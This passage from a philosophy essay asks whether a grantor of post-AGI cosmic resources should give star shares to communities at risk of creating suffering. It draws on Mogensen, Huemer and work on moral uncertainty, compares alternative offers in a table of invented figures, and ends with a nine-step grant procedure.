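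Carlsmith's argument also points to a problem with comparing each share to an empty star. If the grantor refuses the retributive faith, it could give the star to a second contemplative order, which would score 98 instead of the faith's 22. But if the grantor always chose the highest-scoring use, every star would go to the community it likes best. Carlsmith does care what most resources are used for, since he thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. The grantor can respect both concerns by first fixing the size of each share, then asking only whether this community should have its share.

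### If suffering may never be traded

Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for a life of torture. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this follows from two claims that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living makes the overall change one for the worse.

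With some standard assumptions about comparing populations, the first claim implies that one tortured life is worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones, one tortured life also outweighs any number of good ones. Mogensen doesn't say we should accept this conclusion, and thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable.

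People sometimes support the conclusion with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Some citizens leave when they learn of her. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using her, and because leaving avoids complicity. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, though rescuing her would still destroy the city.

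A leak is closer to Mogensen's second case, since the faith's temples don't depend on the suffering of anyone in a hidden hell. But the grantor supplied the star, so it isn't just a bystander.

A rule against ever trading suffering seems to forbid any share with a leak above zero. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examines three ways of applying such absolute rules when the outcome is uncertain:

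- If any risk at all is unacceptable, almost every action is wrong. Excluding a community wouldn't be safe either, because it might fight back or build its hell somewhere else.
- If the rule applies only when the harm is certain, it almost never applies, since nobody can be certain that a share will lead to torment.
- If the rule applies above some level of risk, grants that are acceptable one at a time can be unacceptable together. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the grantor approves a thousand communities, each just below it. The chance of at least one hell is then about 63 percent.

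Huemer compares this with criminal trials. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person can't demand absolute certainty of guilt, because then no court could convict anyone. But under any lower standard, a large enough system of courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that views with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One practical approach is to limit the total risk from all grants combined. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and there are a thousand communities, each could have a risk of about 1 in a million. The limit is still arbitrary, and a grantor that wants to admit more communities has to make each of them safer.

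If an absolute rule counts torment as infinitely bad, it determines every average across moral views, however unlikely the grantor thinks the rule is. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses an alternative for charitable donations, in which donors split their money among causes in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend them. A grantor with 10 percent credence in the absolute rule could similarly leave a tenth of the stars empty. Someone who believed the rule would still object to any torment that slipped through at the other nine-tenths, but the rule would no longer determine the whole decision.

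### Smaller, nearer, later or without computers

The grantor has more than three options. The table compares four other offers to the retributive faith, again with invented figures.

| Offer | What changes | Score | Score if suffering counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional share | Nothing | 22 | −8 |
| A tenth of the share | Keeps 90% of the surviving good; S falls to 100 | 26.8 | 23.8 |
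| A nearby share | l falls to 0.2%; others lose 15 by giving up the location | 15 | 9 |
| A delayed share | l falls to 0.5%; waiting costs 10% of the surviving good | 22.8 | 7.8 |
| A share without the means to create digital minds | r falls to 0.5, l to 0.1% and E to 5 | 24 | 21 |

Unlike the ordinary conditional share, all four alternatives stay above zero under the heavier weighting, so a grantor that worries most about suffering has better options than exclusion.

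A smaller share works here because the faith needs a limited number of temples. For a community that wants as much of everything as possible, a tenth of the share would bring a tenth of the good and a tenth of the harm, while monitoring might take as many resources as before. Forethought notes that many views are easy to satisfy with a small fraction of cosmic resources, so the grantor could be generous to many communities that hold such views.

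A share near Earth is easier to watch, and help arrives sooner if the monitor fails. But such sites are scarce, and the people who want them most may be those who care about Earth.

Delay gives researchers time to improve monitors and tests for suffering. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals are possible only while people don't yet know who will end up with more. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude it controls, it values this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both would prefer it, but once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

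The grantor can avoid losing such deals by agreeing on shares and bans early and handing over the stars later. Forethought also suggests giving agreements an expiry date or limiting them to certain resources. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake, and having a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when people made them. A delayed grant needs a delivery date or a test that the community can realistically pass, because delaying the grant indefinitely would exclude the community.

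A share without advanced computers suits biological people who want land, temples or forests, but r would be zero for a digital community. The monitor would still have to prevent anyone from building a computer factory, and the inhabitants could still mistreat children and animals. But the monitor would rarely need to look inside anyone's home or mind.

### The procedure

The grantor can take the decision in this order:

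1. Write the ban and apply it to yourself. Stop if you would refuse to live under it, because you have no fair condition to offer.
2. Fix the size of the share before asking what the community wants it for. Stop if the community demands extra stars in return for not causing suffering, since paying would reward extortion.
3. Ask the community what it would keep under the ban, look for substitutes together, and have outsiders check the estimate of r. Stop if r is still close to zero or below it. The community may keep the title to an empty star if it wants one, but send no ships or computers.
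4. Test the monitor against people who are trying to deceive it. Stop if l is not far below s, or if the monitor can report a hell but can't prevent one.
5. Make sure that the monitor will arrive before the settlers, or with them. Stop if they could leave without it.
6. Limit what the monitor can do, and include the remaining danger in E. Stop if whoever captured it could rule the community.
7. Check that rG > lS + E with several weights for suffering, adding good and bad both separately and together. Stop if the share fails on views you take seriously and a smaller, nearer, later or computer-free share fails too.
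8. Add this community's risk to the risk from every earlier grant. Stop if the total exceeds the limit you set at the start.
9. Agree on who may correct the definitions and how the community can challenge a ruling. Stop if nobody could correct a mistake after the ships have left.
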